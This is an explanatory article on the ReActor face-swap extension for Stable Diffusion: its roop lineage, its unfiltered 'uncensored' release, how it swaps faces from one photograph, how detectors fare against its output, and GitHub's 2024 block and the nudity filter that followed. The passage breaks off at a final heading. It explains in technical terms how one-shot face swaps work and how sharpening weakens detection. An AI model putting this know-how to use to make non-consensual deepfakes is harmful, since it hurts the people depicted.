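# The ReActor face-swap extension for Stable Diffusion and its removal from GitHub

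## What is ReActor, and where did it come from?

ReActor is a free program that replaces the face in an image with a face from a single photograph. A developer who goes by Gourieff built it as an add-on for Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download and run on their own computer. ReActor became known because Gourieff advertised it as having no filter against sexual images, and because GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, later blocked it under a 2024 rule on deepfake tools. It returned with a nudity detector that stops the program from processing pictures it classifies as sexual.

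A deepfake is an image, video or recording altered or generated with machine learning so that a real person appears in it. Dehghani and Saberi (2025), in *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content*, date the first deepfakes to 2017 and count face swapping among the four main branches of the field. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person, including synthetic ones, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. A face swapper produces NCII whenever a user puts a real person's face on a sexual picture without their consent. People in the field call such software dual-use because it can also be used for harmless purposes, such as costume tests and jokes.

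Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture, but it has no buttons or menus of its own, so most people run it through a separate interface. Two free interfaces are AUTOMATIC1111 WebUI, which puts the controls on a browser page, and ComfyUI, where the user builds a diagram by connecting boxes called nodes, each of which does one step of the work. Outside developers can write add-ons for both, called extensions in WebUI and nodes in ComfyUI, and ReActor exists in both forms.

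Developers keep such projects in repositories, online folders that hold the code and its history. GitHub lets anyone fork a public repository, which means making a copy that can be developed separately. ReActor began as a fork of an earlier project.

### From roop to ReActor

ReActor traces back to roop, a face-swap program by a developer called s0md3v. The roop repository appeared on GitHub on 28 May 2023, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. In its README, the introductory text on a repository's front page, s0md3v wrote: "You only need one image of the desired face. No dataset, no training." s0md3v also released sd-webui-roop, a version for the AUTOMATIC1111 WebUI.

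Gourieff's program is a fork of that extension, as GitHub showed at the top of its page. It was first called Roop-GE, according to *ReActor Node for ComfyUI*, a listing by RunComfy, which rents out ready-made ComfyUI installations. Users were already filing requests under the name ReActor by December 2023. The ComfyUI version had a slightly different origin, because another developer, ssitu, had already made a roop node for that interface. Gourieff credits both ssitu and the makers of roop in the node's README, which ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI* reproduces. The versions with a nudity detector are called ComfyUI-ReActor and, for the WebUI, sd-webui-reactor-sfw, where "sfw" stands for "safe for work".

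By then s0md3v had given up on roop. While s0md3v was taking a break in July and August 2023, another developer with permission to edit the project added what s0md3v called a "problematic video" to its documentation. Someone told s0md3v about it two weeks later. In the notice that closed the project, s0md3v called this a complete breach of trust and declined to keep overseeing software "with such ethical issues". A later version of the notice, which ecosyste.ms copied in May 2025, mentions only a lack of interest and time. s0md3v left the code up, so anyone could still build on it, and told users that roop still worked but would get no more updates.

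### One photograph instead of a training set

Roop and its descendants differ from the tools that first made deepfakes notorious in one practical respect, which is that the user trains nothing.

The original Deepfakes software of 2017 used autoencoders, which consist of an encoder that compresses a face into a numerical description and a decoder that rebuilds the face from that description. The user trained one autoencoder on video of each person and then swapped the decoders, so that one person's expression came out with the other person's features. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (2022) notes that early methods like this one required a lot of material on both people and slow training for each new pair of people.

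DeepFaceLab, an open-source program released in 2018, made this method much more polished but did not remove its main burden. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, divide the job into extraction, training and conversion. The software first finds, aligns and cuts out the faces in two videos, one of each person. A neural network then learns both faces. Finally, the program fits the generated face into the picture, matches the skin colour, blends the edges and sharpens the result. More footage generally gives a better swap. When Petrov and colleagues compared their program with its rivals, they limited training to an average of three hours on a consumer graphics card, using a lightweight model whose faces measured only 96 by 96 pixels.

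That work produces a model for only one pair of faces. Dehghani and Saberi call this type one-to-one and contrast it with many-to-many models, which can put any face on any other. ReActor is many-to-many. It uses a model already trained by the face-analysis project InsightFace, so the user supplies just one photograph of the person and a picture to put the face into. Gourieff promised fast results even on a computer without a powerful graphics card.

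None of this was new in 2023. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* had already described methods that swap any two faces without retraining, and it listed phone apps such as Reface and ZAO that let people with no technical knowledge swap faces. ReActor instead offered the technique as a free program that ran on the user's own machine, inside an image generator that could supply the picture to receive the face.

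The convenience came with lower quality. FaceSwapLab's developer, whose WebUI extension was built on the same InsightFace model, told users to keep their expectations realistic and think of the extension as a low-cost alternative to a LoRA. A LoRA is a small file that adjusts an image generator, for instance so that it can draw a specific person, but someone must first train the LoRA on pictures of that person.

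*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict particular people, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. They had been downloaded just under 15 million times in total since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models that the study examined in detail, 96% targeted women, and the people depicted ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. These figures cover a related technique and don't measure how people used ReActor, but they show how large the demand for likenesses of real people was. Because ReActor needed only one photograph, its users could depict anyone with a single portrait online, without collecting a set of pictures or finding a model that someone else had already trained.

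### What Gourieff promised, and what the program did

Most projects closely related to ReActor had safeguards meant to block sexual images. s0md3v wrote that roop had measures against inappropriate content "such as nudity". According to sd-webui-roop's README, a built-in check stops the program from processing such material, and the project might shut down or watermark its output if the law required it.

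FaceSwapLab's developer went further, explaining that they objected to putting a real person's face on sexual content, not to sexual content itself. The software could not reliably tell a real person's face from an invented one, so the developer refused in advance all requests for an option to switch the filter off.

Gourieff, by contrast, advertised ReActor's lack of a filter. In June 2024, the headline of its README described the extension as "without NSFW filter (uncensored, use it on your own responsibility)". NSFW, "not safe for work", usually refers to sexual material. The README also listed the missing filter as a feature, alongside support for several faces and for Mac computers. Gourieff justified this by writing that the extension was "aimed at highly developed intellectual people, not at perverts". Mature people, Gourieff argued, could tell good from bad and would take full responsibility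 for what they did, while no filter would help others until they came to understand this for themselves.

A disclaimer further down the same page had a very different tone. In it, the developers acknowledged that the software could be used unethically and committed to "preventative measures" against such use. They advised users who worked with a real person's face to get that person's consent and to label the result as a deepfake when posting it. By using the extension, users also agreed not to create anything that breaks the law, harms a person, spreads harmful material or misinformation, or targets vulnerable groups. The disclaimer made users responsible for what they did with the extension.

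The developers promised to prevent abuse, but the same page advertised that ReActor lacked the most obvious means of preventing it. Much of the disclaimer matches sd-webui-roop's almost word for word, including the promise of preventive measures. In the older text, the next sentence specified the measure, which was the built-in check. Gourieff's version keeps the promise but omits that sentence, as well as the one about watermarks and a possible shutdown. The contradiction may therefore owe as much to careless editing as to bad faith.

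Gourieff's position has some merit. A nudity detector can't detect consent, so it also stops an artist working with an invented face, or an adult who wants to alter their own pictures. The disclaimer also forbids the abuse, at least on paper, since NCII plainly harms a person. But nothing in the program enforced that prohibition. Even the request for consent was only a suggestion, and it was addressed to the user, who had a reason to ignore it. The person in the photograph had agreed to nothing, and Gourieff's argument leaves their protection to the user's conscience. FaceSwapLab's developer, working with the same underlying model, had started from that person's interests and reached the opposite conclusion.

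Written rules without a technical barrier were not unusual on GitHub. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes faceswap, one of the earliest controversial deepfake repositories, where some contributors created anonymous accounts to contribute. Programmers normally gain status from work on a popular GitHub project, so the paper takes the anonymity as a sign that they knew what people would do with the tool. Faceswap has a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content, but *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) found no real technical obstacle enforcing it. ReActor's arrangement was much the same in practice, though Gourieff was more open about it.

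The two legitimate uses Gourieff names in the README, animating a custom character and using the character as a model for clothing, also come from roop. Both make sense for people who work with image generators, which tend to draw a somewhat different face each time, because a swap can keep one character recognisable across a series of pictures. ReActor can also blend several faces into a new one, and Gourieff's own example combined four actresses. None of these uses requires sexual content, and consent is hardly an issue for an invented character.

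### How popular was it?

The available figures come from different dates and versions of the program. GitHub users star a repository to bookmark it or show approval, so star counts are the usual rough measure of attention. The counts for the filtered versions come from ecosyste.ms' *Gourieff / ComfyUI-ReActor* and SourcePulse's *sd-webui-reactor-sfw by Gourieff*.

| Project | Date | Stars | Forks | Source |
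|---|---|---|---|---|
| faceswap | autumn 2023 | over 45,000 | – | *Moderating Model Marketplaces* |
| DeepFaceLab | 2025 | 17,200 | – | *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* |
| roop | May 2025 | 29,760 | 6,742 | ecosyste.ms |
| ReActor, original WebUI version | June 2024 | – | 243 | GitHub |
| ReActor, first ComfyUI version | January 2025 | about 1,780 | – | RunComfy |
| ComfyUI-ReActor (filtered) | summer 2025 | 647 | 119 | ecosyste.ms |
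| sd-webui-reactor-sfw (filtered) | November 2025 | 263 | – | SourcePulse |

By this measure, ReActor was small compared with roop or faceswap, but in early June 2024 its users were opening a new bug report or request almost every day.

These numbers show little else. People can install an extension without starring or forking it, one person can use it many times, and many forks are never touched again. The lower counts for the filtered versions also don't prove that users left because of the filter. ComfyUI-ReActor was a new repository that had started again from zero about seven months before the count, and the table has no earlier star count for the WebUI version to compare with the 263.

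Stars and forks measure harm least of all. Nobody appears to have published a count or estimate of the NCII made with ReActor. Either would be hard to produce, since most swaps happen on private computers and a finished picture does not normally show which program made it.

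## How does ReActor replace a face?

ReActor replaces a face by passing the picture through a series of neural networks that other people trained. Gourieff credits them in the README that ComfyDeploy reproduces. InsightFace made both the package that finds and recognises faces and inswapper, the model that draws the new face. GFPGAN and CodeFormer, which sharpen the result, come from two other groups.

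Inswapper is the most important model in this chain and the least documented. No paper appears to describe it. Anyone can download and run the model file and see its inputs and outputs, but outsiders have to infer much of how it works from similar models with published designs.

### From photograph to embedding

ReActor copies a face from a source image onto a target image. A detector locates the faces in both images and marks their landmarks, which *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) defines as a set of fixed positions on the face. Programs often align a face using five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. If an image shows several people, ReActor normally sorts the faces by size, starting with the largest.

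A recognition network then turns the source face into a face embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Photographs of the same person should give similar lists even when the lighting or expression changes. ReActor's recognition network uses ArcFace, a training method that InsightFace dates to 2018. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes them away from everyone else's by a set margin. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

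cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the embeddings of two faces. The program computes a · b by multiplying each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adding up the products. ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the embeddings, each calculated as the square root of the sum of the embedding's squared numbers. Dividing by both lengths makes the result depend only on the embeddings' directions, so it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite).

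Many programs, including the face swapper in *DiffFace* (2022), scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity of embeddings a and b is their dot product, a · b. For example, two invented embeddings of two numbers each, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match. The similarity between (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

One photograph is enough because the network that produces the embedding has already learned from many other people's faces how faces differ, so it only has to place the new face among them. ReActor can also save the embedding as a small file and reuse it later without the photograph.

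### Redrawing the target face

Inswapper works on a face in a standard position, upright and always the same size. The program gets the target face there with a similarity transform, which moves, rotates and resizes it without distorting its shape:

x′ = s (x cos θ − y sin θ) + t₁

y′ = s (x sin θ + y cos θ) + t₂

A point at (x, y) in the target image moves to (x′, y′) in the standard square. The scale s resizes the face, θ is the angle of rotation, and t₁ and t₂ shift the face horizontally and vertically. The program picks these four values to bring the landmarks as close as possible to their standard places, usually by minimising the sum of the squared distances. Five landmarks have ten coordinates, so four values can rarely make them all fit exactly.

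Inswapper then takes the aligned target face, at 128 by 128 pixels, and the source embedding. It generates a new face of the same size, with the source's identity and the target's pose, expression and lighting. InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025), a promotional article, describes the model as an encoder-decoder, the same basic design as the original Deepfakes software. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) adds that it is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while a rival learns to tell them from real ones.

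How inswapper uses the embedding to draw a face has to be inferred, and the best guide is SimSwap, a 2020 face swapper whose design is public. According to Pirogov and Artemev, SimSwap injects the identity into the features that its encoder extracts from the target. It does this through adaptive instance normalisation, which resets the average and spread of each set of features to values computed from the embedding. The decoder then builds the face from the altered features. During training, the model gets a better score the higher the cosine similarity between the generated face and the source. *NullSwap* (2025) describes this combination of embedding and injection as the popular approach to swapping arbitrary faces, and inswapper probably works in much the same way.

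*ALADDIN* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev et al., 2026) calls inswapper's training procedure "undocumented" but identifies the recognition network that produces its embeddings as an ArcFace model trained on the WebFace600K photo collection. This fits ReActor's README, which lists a recognition model with a matching name.

Once inswapper has drawn the new face, the program reverses the similarity transform to give it the original face's position, angle and size. A soft mask hides the join. *RLDF* (Reddy and Das, 2026) uses such a mask to build test images. Pixels with a mask value of 1 show the new face, those with a value of 0 keep the old picture, and those along the edge mix the two in proportion to the value.

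### Detail from neither photograph

Suppose the face in the target image is 512 pixels wide. The program shrinks it to a quarter of that width, so s is 0.25, and inswapper redraws it at 128 by 128. When the new face is enlarged to the original size, each generated pixel has to cover a 4 by 4 block, or 16 pixels, in the final picture. Plain enlargement can smooth the transitions between these blocks, but it can't restore eyelashes or skin texture, so the face looks blurred next to sharp hair and clothing.

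The restoration model adds the missing detail. GFPGAN and CodeFormer were designed to repair damaged or blurry portraits, using what they learned from large numbers of sharp faces. CodeFormer stores this information in a codebook, a fixed set of learned building blocks, and rebuilds the blurred face from the best-matching entries. GFPGAN uses a network that can already generate realistic faces. With both models, the fine detail is a plausible guess and doesn't come from the source or target image.

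According to Gourieff's README, restoration will "enhance face details and make your result more accurate". It does enhance details, but the claim about accuracy is doubtful, because the restorer has no access to the person's real skin or eyelashes and can only make the face more convincing. Pirogov and Artemev judged that this kind of sharpening could make even low-resolution swaps look indistinguishable from real photographs.

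### The swap happens outside Stable Diffusion

None of these steps involves Stable Diffusion. ReActor receives a picture from the interface and returns a picture. According to the README on ComfyDeploy, the target can come from any node that outputs an image, including one that just opens a file. A user can therefore generate the target with Stable Diffusion or use an ordinary photograph without running the image generator.

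Safeguards inside the image generator therefore don't restrict the swap. Even if the generator's developers remove nude pictures from its training data or make it unable to draw a particular person, ReActor can still add that person's face to a finished picture. A check that covers every swap has to be in the swapping program itself, where Gourieff later put the nudity detector.

Diffusion models, the class that includes Stable Diffusion, can also swap faces. Shchekotov and colleagues note that these models usually produce more realistic faces than GANs but need tens of passes through the network for each picture, while a GAN needs one. The single pass helps explain why ReActor can run on modest computers.

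### Where swaps fail

The similarity transform can straighten a head that tilts towards one shoulder, but it can't turn a profile to face the camera. In a side view, some landmarks are hidden and the rest sit close together, so inswapper gets a crop with half the face missing. Shchekotov and colleagues report that models of this type produce visible flaws when the two faces differ greatly in pose or shape, or when something covers part of the face.

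The model may paint facial features over a hand, a microphone or a strand of hair in front of the face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes an optional mask that keeps such objects out of the swapped area in FaceFusion, a related program that also uses InsightFace embeddings. ReActor offers masking too. The same paper lists turning the head and putting a hand over the face among the usual tasks in liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of a camera.

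Even a clean swap changes only the face. The hair, ears, neck and outline of the head remain those of the person in the target image, so a narrow face on a broad head may not look much like the person it came from. Large age differences and unusual faces also weaken the likeness in current face swappers, including the newest.

Shchekotov and colleagues measured some of these weaknesses on 1,000 pairs of portraits, comparing their own model with twelve existing ones. Inswapper preserved identity well. Its average cosine similarity to the source face was 0.60, the second highest among the twelve, and the correct source ranked first among all 1,000 in 90.3% of cases. The similarity score is slightly inflated because the test used the same recognition network that supplies inswapper's embeddings; with a different network, the score was 0.56. Inswapper did worst of all on expression, with an error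 of 1.52 compared with 0.63 for the best existing model. A ReActor swap may therefore be easy to recognise as a particular person but have the wrong expression.

### Can detectors recognise these swaps?

Several research groups have tested detection software on inswapper's output. None of the three tests below used ReActor itself or put faces into Stable Diffusion images, so they show how detectable the underlying model's traces are under somewhat different conditions.

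Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, made more than 500,000 fakes with inswapper and SimSwap. They took face photographs from three public collections and paired people of the same gender. In one collection, they also matched age group and race. They then ran six freely available detectors, none of which had been trained on those collections.

Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing gives 50% and perfect sorting gives 100%. They also repeated the test after sharpening the pictures with GPEN, a restoration model that ReActor supports, so the second column better reflects what a ReActor user would produce.

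| Detector | AUC on inswapper images | AUC after sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| MAT | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| SBI | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| CADDM | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| FaceForensics++ | 56.7% | 20.8% |
| RECCE | 56.1% | 68.1% |
| M2TR | 53.9% | 50.6% |

Only two of the six detectors did clearly better than guessing on the unsharpened images. Sharpening had no consistent effect, but it pushed the FaceForensics++ detector so far below 50% that the detector mostly rated fakes as more genuine than real photographs. MAT had the best result, but at the standard cut-off it classified only 53.7% of the inswapper test pictures correctly. Most of the detectors often flagged real photographs as fake.

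Newer detectors can do much better. In *Celeb-DF++*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) retrained eight on older face-swap videos of celebrities and tested them on inswapper videos. One detector, Effort, reached a per-video AUC of 97.1%, and the other seven scored between 67.2% and 79.0%. Heavy video compression also reduced Effort's single-frame AUC, from 95.4% to 81.8%.

Reddy and Das report still higher figures for most detectors. Of the twelve existing detectors they tested on inswapper images, nine scored at least 80%, and the full range was 47% to 96%. But the test images came from the same video collection the detectors had trained on, though they showed different people, and most of the fakes replaced only part of a face, such as the eyes or mouth. RECCE scored 92% here and 56.1% in the Sumsub test. This wide gap suggests that a detector's score depends heavily on how closely the test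 images resemble its training material, and a picture found online may resemble it very little.

### Who may use inswapper?

InsightFace publishes its code under the permissive MIT licence, but its *Enterprise Face & Person AI* limits the trained models to non-commercial academic research and offers commercial licences separately. Gourieff's README repeats the restriction and directs anyone with commercial plans to train their own models or find others. Read literally, the terms exclude most hobbyists as well as businesses, since putting a friend's face on a film poster is not academic research.

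InsightFace's *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* says the company will review the intended use before granting any licence, and it rules out harmful or illegal purposes. Its two newer and more accurate models, Dax and Evi, run only on servers that customers reach through a paid interface. But InsightFace can't review how people use Inswapper, because the file is already on their computers.

Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disabled one uploaded copy of inswapper after a request from the model's author. Hugging Face's *Access to this model has been disabled* also cites the lack of a specified redistribution licence in the model's original repository.

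A developer called somanchiu has tried to replace inswapper by reproducing it in a project called ReSwapper. Unlike InsightFace, ReSwapper publishes its training code along with the trained model. RepositoryStats' *somanchiu / ReSwapper* dates the repository to 28 October 2024 and lists its licence as AGPL-3.0, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code.

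ReActor soon added support for ReSwapper. Gourieff welcomed it as a step towards an alternative but wrote that "Inswapper still has the best similarity". ReSwapper may not have caught up since, because its development seems to have stalled. In April 2026, the software index pt-edge (2026) listed the last change to ReSwapper's code as 14 June 2025.

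## Why did GitHub disable ReActor, and how did it return?

GitHub disabled ReActor around the start of 2025, most likely under a rule on deepfake tools that took effect in May 2024. Gourieff added a nudity detector and brought the program back. GitHub does not appear to have named ReActor in any public statement, so the best evidence for its reasons is the wording of the rule, its treatment of similar projects and the changes Gourieff made.

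### DeepNude and the WebUI

GitHub had to decide how to handle such tools as early as 2019, when an app called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it after a public backlash and conceded that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". By then, users had built their own versions and uploaded the code to GitHub. GitHub removed these copies, as Thalen reported in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos* (2019). GitHub had no rule on deepfake tools yet and cited a guideline against pornographic content.

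A GitHub spokesperson told the news site Motherboard, in a report that Canal Meio reposted, that the company investigated abuse reports but did not proactively monitor what users uploaded, so a new copy can stay up until someone reports it. In an April 2024 letter to GitHub, *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024), the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, wrote that DeepNude's original code was still on the site. NCOSE also counted 68 repositories for "nudifying" photographs, up from 54 nine months earlier.

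The same letter describes a brief suspension of AUTOMATIC1111's WebUI, the interface for which Gourieff later wrote ReActor. GitHub suspended it in late 2022 because the project provided textual embeddings (small files that teach Stable Diffusion a new subject or style) that let users make sexual images of people who appeared to be minors. GitHub restored the repository in early 2023 after the links to these files were removed. The program itself could still produce sexual images, so GitHub seems to have objected to the files the project linked to.

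### The rule of May 2024

On 18 April 2024, GitHub proposed a rule on deepfakes in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. The rule bans projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), misinformation or disinformation with synthetic or altered media. GitHub invited comments until 20 May. The rule took effect the next day with its wording unchanged, according to *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024), an account by GitHub staff.

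"Designed for" refers to a program's purpose, while the other verbs also cover how its developers present it. So a face swapper with many harmless uses can break the rule if its developers encourage people to make NCII with it.

GitHub modelled the rule on its 2021 malware policy. Under that policy, security researchers may publish code that exploits weaknesses in other software, because defenders learn from it, but nobody may use GitHub to carry out an attack. Similarly, GitHub wanted to keep deepfake research and general-purpose tools while removing projects aimed at abuse. The comparison is imperfect because software makers can often fix a weakness after researchers publish an exploit, but no such fix exists for a person whose photograph is already online.

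GitHub cited the coming elections, several prominent cases of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and a wave of proposed laws as its reasons. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) claimed credit. It had put GitHub on its "Dirty Dozen List" of companies for a second year and published the list on 10 April, eight days before the proposal. NCOSE called the timing "highly unlikely to be a coincidence" in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*.

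The campaign may have had some influence. NCOSE had sent a copy of its letter to Margaret Tucker, GitHub's public policy manager and one of the three staff members who later described the rule's origins. But their account mentions only the elections and the prominent cases, and NCOSE complained that GitHub never answered its emails. The rule also meets only part of the first of NCOSE's five demands, a ban on software that makes sexual deepfakes. The others included proactive moderation, parental controls and bans on tools that collect pornographic images.

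### Did the rule cover Photoshop?

GitHub held the debate on a public page, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. Most of the criticism was about the rule's vagueness. One commenter asked whether Stable Diffusion and its interfaces would have to leave GitHub, since people often use them to make sexual pictures of a specific person. A GitHub employee replied that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools. It would apply to tools made specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or disinformation, and to tools that encouraged either. GitHub would consider a project's context, "how its intended use is described" and other factors.

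The commenter had already objected that exempting Stable Diffusion would make the rule largely ineffective, because people could still use the software to make deepfakes. The employee answered that the rule would make tools "configured for harm" much less available to a mass audience. GitHub expected the rule only to make deepfakes less convenient, not to prevent them.

Another commenter pointed out that developers could get around the rule by changing their marketing, much as shops sell sex toys as massage wands. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends partly on how developers describe their work, because they can rewrite a README in minutes without changing the program. GitHub came closest to answering this objection when it mentioned "other factors".

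iperov, the developer of DeepFaceLab, complained that "even Photoshop falls under" the wording. Someone else asked whether kitchen knives should be banned too. Read literally, the rule could cover any capable image editor, since such an editor could be said to "support" the making of NCII. GitHub clearly didn't intend that reading, but it gave its assurances about general-purpose tools in the announcement and in staff comments, and the rule itself contains no exemption for them. iperov therefore had some reason to worry that GitHub might interpret the rule more strictly a year later.

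iperov also warned that removals would drive deepfake developers underground and leave researchers with "nothing to train deepfake detectors from". Instead of publishing a new face-replacement method, iperov would offer it only to "VIP customers". Detectors do tend to work best on fakes that resemble their training material, so losing access to new methods could hurt. But detector researchers mainly need the pictures that a method produces, and they can often make those with the finished model alone, as several groups did with inswapper.

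GitHub replied that it wanted to keep such research public and that DeepFaceLab could stay "with a few modifications".

### Did GitHub remove DeepFaceLab?

GitHub wanted links to MrDeepFakes removed. Users of that site uploaded sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities. iperov protested that the links led only to the site's forum, but the forum was hardly separate from the rest of the site. Vice wrote that hosting and developing celebrity deepfake pornography was the site's "entire reason for being". NCOSE reported that GitHub was among the ten websites that sent MrDeepFakes the most visitors in February 2024. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after losing a key service provider, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

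During the debate, iperov wrote that GitHub would remove DeepFaceLab within three days. NCOSE later announced that GitHub had removed it, but the available records contradict this. A copy of iperov's GitHub profile from 29 May 2024, eight days after the rule took effect, lists DeepFaceLab as a "public archive", which means the repository is read-only but anyone can still view and copy it. Ecosyste.ms still recorded the project in July, with about 46,000 stars and 10,000 forks. The 17,200 stars in the first section's table come from a later count, and the difference is unexplained.

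The project page for Petrov and colleagues' software has a notice that its owner archived it on 13 November 2024. iperov may have reopened the page after it was first archived, then archived it again. The page now lists only a Discord channel under communication groups, which suggests that iperov did remove the forum links. A short block between these dates is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

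### When did the block happen?

ReActor's block is easy to misdate to 2024, the year of the rule. The surviving records place it several months later.

| Date | Record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | The rule takes effect | Tucker and colleagues |
| 10 June 2024 | A user reports a bug in the original WebUI version | GitHub |
| 6 January 2025 | Last recorded update of the original ComfyUI version | RunComfy |
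| Around late January or early February 2025 | A user starts a thread called "Reactor GitHub disabled" | Hugging Face |
| Around February 2025 | Last change to the filtered WebUI version | SourcePulse |

A developer can't update a disabled repository, so the ComfyUI version must still have been available on 6 January. A user in the Hugging Face thread had noticed a block by about the end of that month. The date is approximate because a copy of the page from 2 March 2025 gives the thread's age only as "about 1 month". The version numbers also fit this sequence, since RunComfy's listing of the original describes version 0.5.1 and Gourieff introduced the nudity detector in 0.5.2.

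It is less clear whether GitHub disabled both versions together. The thread's title doesn't specify a version, and the bug report shows only that the WebUI version was still up three weeks into the new rule. Gourieff described the new ComfyUI version as "based on blocked ReActor", but the earlier description had called the node an adaptation of the WebUI extension, so "blocked ReActor" could mean the extension, the old node or both. Filtered versions of both existed by about February 2025, so it is plausible that GitHub blocked the two close together. But Gourieff could also have changed one version as a precaution after losing the other.

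### Why ReActor?

If GitHub disabled ReActor under its 2024 rule, it did so more than seven months after the rule took effect. GitHub may not have received a report about ReActor during that time. It had contacted iperov, the developer of DeepFaceLab, on its own initiative, but DeepFaceLab was a far more prominent project.

The most obvious problem was that Gourieff's headline advertised the WebUI extension as uncensored. A missing filter alone probably didn't break the rule. GitHub told a commenter that the rule would generally not prohibit uncensored AI models, or code for uncensoring models for research, unless a project was specifically for NCII or disinformation. ReActor's README also named harmless uses and advised users to get consent.

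But ReActor was a tool for putting one person's face on another's picture, not a research project, so GitHub's staff could easily have read "uncensored" as a suggestion to make sexual deepfakes. That would fit the rule's ban on projects that "suggest in any way" the creation of NCII, and GitHub had said it would consider how developers described their tools.

Gourieff's response is the strongest evidence that GitHub disabled ReActor over sexual content. Gourieff added a nudity detector to the new version and described it in the list of changes, which ComfyDeploy reproduces, as an "NSFW-detector to not violate GitHub rules". The other possibility, a dispute over InsightFace's licence, would not explain the detector, and the new version still uses InsightFace's inswapper model. Gourieff may have acted on a message from GitHub or guessed what GitHub wanted.

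According to Tucker and colleagues, GitHub's moderators can't edit a user's file or hide part of a repository, so they couldn't have deleted the headline themselves. They can put a warning in front of a project, require visitors to log in or block access in particular countries. Disabling a repository is an "all-or-nothing decision" that GitHub tries to avoid. Once the rule was in effect, GitHub took down some projects and gave other developers a chance to make changes first. It is unknown whether Gourieff got that chance.

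### A new label and a nudity detector

Gourieff labelled the new ComfyUI version "SFW-Friendly" and wrote that it now had a nudity detector "to avoid using this software with 18+ content". In November 2025, SourcePulse listed the repository for the filtered WebUI version as two years old, so Gourieff may have reused or renamed an older one.

The ComfyUI version uses a model called vit-base-nsfw-detector, according to Ecosyste.ms' *gourieff/comfyui-reactor issues and pull requests*. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a type of neural network that divides a picture into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers and computes how the squares relate to each other. Developers train such a classifier on pictures that people have labelled as sexual or harmless. It then gives each new picture a score, and the program blocks the picture if the score is above a set threshold.

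The score depends on what is visible in the picture, regardless of whose face is in it. ReActor changes only the face, so any nudity in the final picture was already in the target image. A check before the swap should therefore give nearly the same result as a check afterwards.

When the detector blocks a swap, the user probably gets a black picture. Several users reported completely black output after the detector was added, and one report drew 14 comments before Gourieff's project marked it as solved. The reports' titles don't give a cause, though, and software faults can also produce black images.

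Any such detector will block some harmless pictures (false positives) and let some sexual ones through (false negatives). As a made-up example, suppose users submit 1,000 pictures, 100 of them sexual, and the detector catches 95% of the sexual pictures but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would block 95 sexual pictures and 45 harmless ones, so almost a third of the blocked pictures would be harmless. Five sexual pictures would get through. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless pictures but let more sexual ones through.

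The people who notice these errors are mostly users whose pictures the program has blocked. Someone whose face appears in a fake that got through is unlikely to know which program made it, let alone file a bug report. The requests in the new repository reflect this imbalance. One user proposed removing the detector, and that request was closed. Another proposed letting users set the threshold, and that request was still open when Ecosyste.ms copied the list. Judging by the titles in that list, no one requested a stricter filter.

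### What a nudity check cannot judge

GitHub's rule concerns consent, which a nudity detector can't detect. The detector should block a nude image of an adult who agreed to the swap as well as one of a classmate who doesn't know about it. Gourieff had rejected that trade-off when advertising the original version.

The detector also misses harmful fakes that contain no nudity, although GitHub's rule covers disinformation as well as NCII. A user could put a colleague's face on a picture of someone being arrested, or a politician's face on a photograph from an extremist rally. Even a sexual fake might pass if the person is clothed and the humiliation comes from the pose or the caption.

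## What do removals and filters achieve?

Nobody appears to have measured whether fewer people made NCII after GitHub disabled ReActor. Disabling it did not stop installed copies from working, and unfiltered code stayed available elsewhere. Users can also remove a filter from open code that runs on their own computers.

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* comes close to calling removal pointless when it argues that new deepfake repositories appear as quickly as old ones disappear, but it doesn't count repositories before and after a removal. A replacement may also attract far fewer users than the original. The closure of the website MrDeepFakes and Civitai's ban on models of real people are related cases that offer firmer evidence.

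### Sexual deepfakes after MrDeepFakes closed

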